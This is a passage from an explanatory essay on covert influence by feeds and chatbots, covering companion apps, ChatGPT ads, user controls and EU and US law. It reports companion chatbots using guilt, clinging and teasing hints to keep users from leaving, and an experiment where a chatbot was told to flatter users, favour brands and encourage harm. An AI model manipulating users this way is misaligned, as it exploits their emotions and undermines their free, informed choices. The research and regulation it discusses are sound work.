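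Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so. The rate was 59% in PolyBuzz, 57% in Talkie, 31% in Replika, 26.5% in Character.ai and 13.5% in Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. Its makers designed it for mental well-being and run it as a public benefit corporation.

Flourish shows that a companion built on a language model need not produce such replies. The reason the other apps produce them is less clear. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Some of these apps also use characters that users invented, and a clingy character may behave as its creator intended. The audit can't show whether a company chose a tactic or the model picked it up through training or role-play.

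To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
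| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered her | 55 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| A plea that she existed only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The researchers say that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. That multiple sounds large because people who received a friendly goodbye sent hardly any messages, but the most effective reply kept people chatting for only about 80 seconds longer.

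Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, while anger led them to send more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept talking, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings. An app that counted only messages would record all of these as engagement.

Users noticed some tactics much more readily than others. About a third of the people in that sample whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm objected, and one called her a "weirdo". Only 4% objected to the hint, although it held people longest. In a separate experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or complain about it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that wanted to retain its users would therefore have a reason to drop the pleading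 and keep the hint, which would make the manipulation harder to recognise.

These tactics also depend on the user saying goodbye. Users said goodbye in only 11.5% of real conversations with Flourish, though people who chatted for longer were more likely to do so.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI was slow to adopt social media's business model of selling ads. In December 2025 it postponed work on ads to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It launched ads early in 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

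OpenAI shows the ads to people on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* said at the start that people could avoid them by buying a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on the Free plan. In October the company announced a trial of picture ads beside the images ChatGPT generates. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reported that the trial would begin in the United States with a few advertisers.

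OpenAI's advertising revenue is growing from a small base. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* puts the company's target at $2.5 billion.

Selecting an ad for ChatGPT works much like the first steps of ranking a feed. According to OpenAI's description, reported by EconoTimes, software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system runs auctions to choose among them. Unless users switch personalisation off, the system also draws on their wider use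 of ChatGPT. Digiday points out that people tell a chatbot about their marriages and money worries, so it has more intimate information than most feeds.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they are always separate and clearly labelled. If it keeps that promise, advertisers cannot buy the kind of slanted recommendation that steered people to sponsored books. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, disputes that the ads are clearly set apart and calls them "barely-distinguished" from the answers.

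OpenAI has announced outside checks on where ChatGPT's ads appear. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS are running trials to verify that ads stay away from unsuitable conversations. These checks protect advertisers' reputations, but they can't show whether ChatGPT describes a sponsor's product more favorably in the answer above the ad. An outsider could test that by asking the same questions from many Free accounts, half of them with ads switched off, and comparing which brands the answers recommend.

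Even that test would miss a less direct effect. Longer conversations create more opportunities to show ads, so a company could gain by making every answer a little more inviting, without favouring any advertiser. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Digiday reports that Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's advertising partnerships, has also said the company would protect users' trust at the expense of revenue.

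Outsiders can't easily verify either statement. OpenAI's description of its user trials in 2025 lists usage patterns among the things it looks at, and a company can favour models that people return to without setting a target for minutes of use. Karnam and colleagues found an increase in follow-up questions in people's chat histories, but it came before the ads, so it can't have earned advertising revenue at the time. It would be more worrying if such questions became more common on plans with ads than on those without.

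*OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, by the software company Stands, contrasts ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude, which it describes as staying free of ads. Without ads, a company is not rewarded for each extra minute of use. But a company funded by subscriptions still has to please its subscribers, and Claude was among the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

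## Do labels, controls and laws restore awareness or choice?

A remedy for covert influence can make people aware of it or change its effects, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. Some people noticed that search results were biased and still moved towards the candidate those results favoured. People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party without knowing why.

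### Disclosure

Disclosure has a mixed record. Marking each slanted search result cut the effect of the slant by about two-thirds, but "Sponsored" labels did little, if anything, to weaken the effect of a chatbot's promotion of books. One possible explanation, apparently untested, is that searchers could skip a marked result and read the next page, while shoppers still depended on the chatbot for descriptions of every book.

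A general statement that software ranks the feed helps people even less, because it doesn't reveal changes in the ranking weights or in the user.

Teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance seems to improve their recognition more than their judgement. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which such training helped people identify emotional manipulation. It helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. In another experiment the paper cites, people who recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted.

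### "Not interested" and the other feed

A "not interested" button lets users object to a recommendation, but the platform decides how much the objection counts. Suppose each video watched to the end adds 1 point to a topic's score, and each press of the button subtracts 5. If a teenager finishes 20 videos about loneliness and presses the button twice, the topic still gains 10 points overall, so the platform recommends more of these videos.

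The European Commission, the European Union's executive, likewise found that TikTok keeps recommending similar videos after users say they aren't interested, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. TikTok disputes this finding and says its users have direct and intuitive control.

Users can also switch to a feed that ignores their personal data, which EU law requires the largest platforms to offer. Only 0.2% of TikTok users do so, according to an official cited in the Armenian news site mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

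This could mean that people like the personalised feed, that they don't know about the alternative, or that the alternative is dull. On X, where the two feeds are tabs on the same screen, 24% of the active American users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological feed. The comparison is rough because a feed of accounts that someone chose to follow is more attractive than one that isn't tailored to anyone. Still, people who never use another feed gain little from having a right to it.

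### Choosing an algorithm

A more ambitious proposal would let people choose who ranks content and products for them. In 1997, Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined online shops and recommenders as separate businesses. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 as "middleware", and the social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds. But this choice protects users only if they can tell which recommender serves them better.

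Schleef (2026) tested this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, using lotteries instead of products so that he could calculate how good each recommendation was for each person. The 284 Americans in his analysis first named the smallest sum they would accept instead of a 50% chance of $10, which showed their attitude to risk. They then made 20 choices, each from a list of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities.

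For half of the choices, an algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. For the other half, a "platform" algorithm also took account of what each lottery would cost the platform:

score = (value to the participant, from 0 to 1) − (expected payout ÷ $10).

Suppose a participant would accept $4 instead of the even chance of $10. By Schleef's formula for attitudes to risk, a certain $5 is worth 0.59 to her, and an even chance of $5 or $10 is worth 0.80. The even chance is better because it pays at least $5 and may pay $10. But the platform algorithm scores it at 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 and the certain $5 at 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09, so it ranks the worse option higher.

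Participants knew the two algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They still reacted to the difference, choosing the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served them and 21.3% of the time with the platform algorithm. This didn't fully protect them, since the lotteries they chose with the platform algorithm paid $0.70 less on average.

Schleef then gave each person a dollar, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. On average they paid a net $0.14 for the better algorithm, but the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much that algorithm had helped them. He concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

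The prices make this result hard to interpret. Everyone started with an even chance of getting either algorithm, and making one certain cost the whole dollar. That was worth paying only if the better algorithm added more than $2 to the value of a choice, and by Schleef's calculation it never did. Everyone would have earned the most by paying nothing. If they had all done so, payments would still have been unrelated to benefits, however well people had judged the algorithms.

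The experiment shows that the people who paid were not reliably those with the most to gain. They had only ten rounds with each algorithm to judge it by, while real users might have reviews or independent tests. Schleef suggests studying what happens when people know more about the algorithms.

### Setting the weights oneself

Users could also set the ranking weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets them do this on X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of 19 values, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3.

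In two experiments in 2025, researchers showed people two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In the first, 141 people tried to pick out the feed ranked by a value they held strongly, and succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants recognised some values much more easily than others, choosing correctly 90% of the time for connection to nature but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

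In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to recognise the resulting feed. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. If people either recognised their feed or guessed, those who had moved more than one slider recognised it only about 23% of the time, and their other correct answers were guesses.

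The sliders nevertheless changed the feeds substantially. Among people who could move all 19, the new order had almost no relation to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06). Their settings also tended to match the values they had reported in a questionnaire. So these people had control over the ranking, but often couldn't see its effect in a feed they had configured minutes earlier.

A platform could therefore offer sliders that did much less than promised, and few users would notice, so outside auditors also need to check such controls. The experiments also used paid volunteers and re-ranked only posts that X had already selected. They did not measure whether people would keep using the sliders or be happier with the result.

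### A dog that barks at chatbots

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings given during a chatbot conversation. Their program, AI Watchdog, is a cartoon dog beside the chat window. A language model separate from the chatbot checks every exchange, and the dog barks when that model flags possible manipulation. The program then identifies the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think again.

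The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They instructed the chatbot to use one of five tactics at ten fixed points in the 28 exchanges: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, introducing an unrequested topic, or encouraging something harmful. For example, it warmly praised one hotel and described another in one flat sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more.

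After each tactic, participants either chose between two named options or decided whether to accept a suggestion. They could also flag any message they found manipulative. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups.

| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
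| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning in the chat that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning in the chat that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four-fifths of the participants flagged nothing. No kind of help detectably increased flagging or participants' later ratings of how much manipulation occurred. But dismissable warnings reduced the share of steered advice that participants followed by 18 percentage points. Half the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

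Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. That may be right, but flagging is a doubtful measure of recognition in the groups with warnings, because once the warning dog has barked and named the tactic, a user has little reason to flag the message too. The later ratings are better evidence of recognition. By the researchers' error counts, people with dismissable warnings saw about 13 warnings each, yet they rated the presence of manipulation at only 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

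Participants may have stopped believing the dog's warnings. About four of the 13 warnings came when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate, and human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of messages sent without that instruction. Frequent false alarms could also have made people wary of all the chatbot's advice. The compliance measure counts only steered advice, so it can't show whether the warnings led people to reject bad suggestions in particular or more suggestions of every kind. The hotel choice is more convincing evidence because the favoured option was worse on price and ratings.

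The groups were also small. The briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effects of the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports the dismissable warning but doesn't show that the other methods fail. Nobody paid for the hotel they picked, and people who see such warnings every day might learn to ignore them.

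### Better rankings that nobody notices

Changing the ranking itself requires no action from users. A platform could demote hostile posts for everyone, as Piccardi and colleagues did for their volunteers. If it did this without telling users, it would be influencing them covertly, even if its intentions were good.

One defence of the change is that the engagement ranking it replaced also influenced users. The change might only replace an unchosen influence with one that somebody is willing to defend.

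This answers people who want a feed with no influence, but it doesn't settle who gets to decide. Some anger at a political party is justified, and demoting posts that express it also means fewer readers for the people who wrote them. The same technique could promote obedience as easily as kindness. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that companies or governments might use value-based ranking to force values on people.

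On Klenk's account, influence can also be manipulative when the intentions behind it are good. If a company picks posts because they make readers feel warmer towards their opponents, whether or not the readers have reason to, it is as indifferent to reasons as a company that picks posts for clicks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise a similar worry about the monitor they invented, which they call a second layer of persuasion on top of the chatbot's. They want independent audits of the monitor too.

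Consent could make such influence acceptable, but agreement to a general data policy, as in Facebook's emotion experiment, counts for very little. Approval of a new ranking also counts for little, because the ranking may have produced that approval. Asking before every adjustment would be more respectful, but few people would keep reading the requests.

The volunteers in the re-ranking experiments gave a more useful kind of consent. They installed software knowing that it could alter their feeds, without agreeing to each alteration. A platform could similarly ask each user once whether it should, for example, show less hostility between parties. It would need to let people refuse without penalty, remind them of the setting occasionally, and publish the change's average effect on users.

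Users would still not notice the ranking at work in any one session, but they would know its purpose and could connect a change in themselves to it, which makes the influence much less covert. This seems the most defensible arrangement. However, the people whose posts lose readers have not consented, and if only a few users opt in, posters will have little reason to become less hostile.

### What EU law requires

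The EU's main law on feeds is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Article 27 addresses awareness by requiring platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must also let users switch between them in the place where the ranked items appear. Platforms can easily meet the duty to explain without informing most users, since few people read terms and conditions.

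Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give users at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender. They don't have to make this option the default or make it appealing, and given TikTok's 0.2% figure, it may matter little in practice.

Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This could cover a hidden or misleading feed setting, but it is less clear whether it covers the ranking itself. The article also excludes practices already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the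 paid blue checkmark deceptive, but that part of the case did not concern how X orders posts.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act have the most potential to change outcomes. They require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections, minors and mental well-being, and to reduce those risks. Platforms must examine their recommender systems as part of this assessment and may have to change them. A regulator can enforce these articles without showing that any user was unaware of the ranking.

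### The TikTok cases

The Commission has used the risk rules against TikTok twice in 2026. In February, it issued preliminary findings that the app's design was addictive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission found that rewarding users with an endless supply of new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings categorically false. Antena 3 reports that in July the Commission also asked Meta to change the "addictive" design of Facebook and Instagram.

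On 6 November, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the ranking in TikTok's "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but, according to the Commission, had not analysed them properly or put adequate safeguards in place. Officials described the case as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

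According to Antena 3, the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and suggests that it stop using viewing time to recommend videos. The Commission also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to reach. Dropping viewing time would be the most drastic of these changes, because it would remove a signal that users give without meaning to. TikTok would also lose much of its information about users' harmless interests, and it might use likes and comments instead, which also have faults.

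An official told reporters that the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to mitk.am. That choice fits the research on politics, which offers little support for the idea that recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos on mental health into depressive and suicidal content. These studies are good evidence of what the feed shows, but it is harder to establish how much worse the feed makes a child who was already struggling.

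The findings are preliminary. TikTok rejects them as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now contest the evidence or offer changes. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By mitk.am's count, this was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and it had not yet fined the company.

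### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Five days later, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the act would ban "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. Article 25 of the DSA leaves commercial practices to the older directive, so the ban would fill part of the gap.

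Adults would be able to switch off features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unprompted notifications, streaks and simulated relationships as examples. Including simulated relationships could mean the rule also applies to companion chatbots, some of which send messages urging users not to leave. But an off switch, like the feed without profiling, helps only people who look for it, and those who have lost track of time are among the least likely to look.

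The enforcement powers may matter more. National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* describes a companion proposal under which the Commission could inspect large companies, require them to explain their algorithms, and fine them up to 6% of turnover. Inspectors with access to a company's own test results could learn things that no label would reveal.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but questions its scope, coherence and ability to protect people. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) warns that one of the proposal's rules could become a formality that people click away, like cookie banners. In early December, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission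 Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### Would the AI Act's ban apply?

The EU's AI Act seems to address covert influence more directly. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but only if they meet every part of a long definition. The table applies that definition to an ordinary engagement-ranked feed and to a chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor's products.

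| What the ban requires | Engagement-ranked feed | Chatbot with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Very probably | Yes |
| Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Doubtful, since the posts are in plain view and the purpose is engagement | Probably, if it presents paid promotion as neutral advice |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing informed decisions | Hard to show for most users | Probably |
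| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show for any one person | Yes for many people, judging by the book experiment |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Possible for vulnerable users | Not from a cheap book, but possible with medicine or a pension |

The ban would therefore not cover most of the influence that experiments have measured. A shift of two degrees on a feeling thermometer is not obviously harm, let alone significant harm. The sponsored chatbot fits the definition much better, but only when a bad choice would cost the user a lot.

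The requirement of a purposeful technique is the hardest to apply to systems that learn. Nobody told Williams and colleagues' chatbot to give harmful advice, for example. Under recital 29 of the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended significant harm, but it is still debatable whether a technique that emerged from training can be purposeful.

The same recital mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. So the ban is not limited to hidden techniques, and in principle it could protect someone like Klenk's Marianne, who knew what Twitter was doing to her. The recital also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

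### American courts and states

The United States has no general federal law on how platforms rank posts. Court cases depend largely on whether a ranked feed counts as the platform's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards. The majority expressly did not decide whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. Engagement-based ranking is close to this kind of feed, although platforms combine it with rules about acceptable content.

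Treating a feed as the company's own speech can also expose the company to lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. A federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar the claim. A year earlier, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

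California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds for children. The laws generally bar platforms from giving minors a feed based on data about them without a parent's consent, but still allow posts from accounts the child follows. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's rule on feeds at a preliminary stage, but blocked a separate rule on displaying like counts.

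These laws change the default, so they don't depend on a child noticing the ranking or finding a setting. They should therefore change what children see much more effectively than a right to switch would. The large experiments with chronological feeds can't show whether this makes children better off, because they studied adults and focused on their politics.
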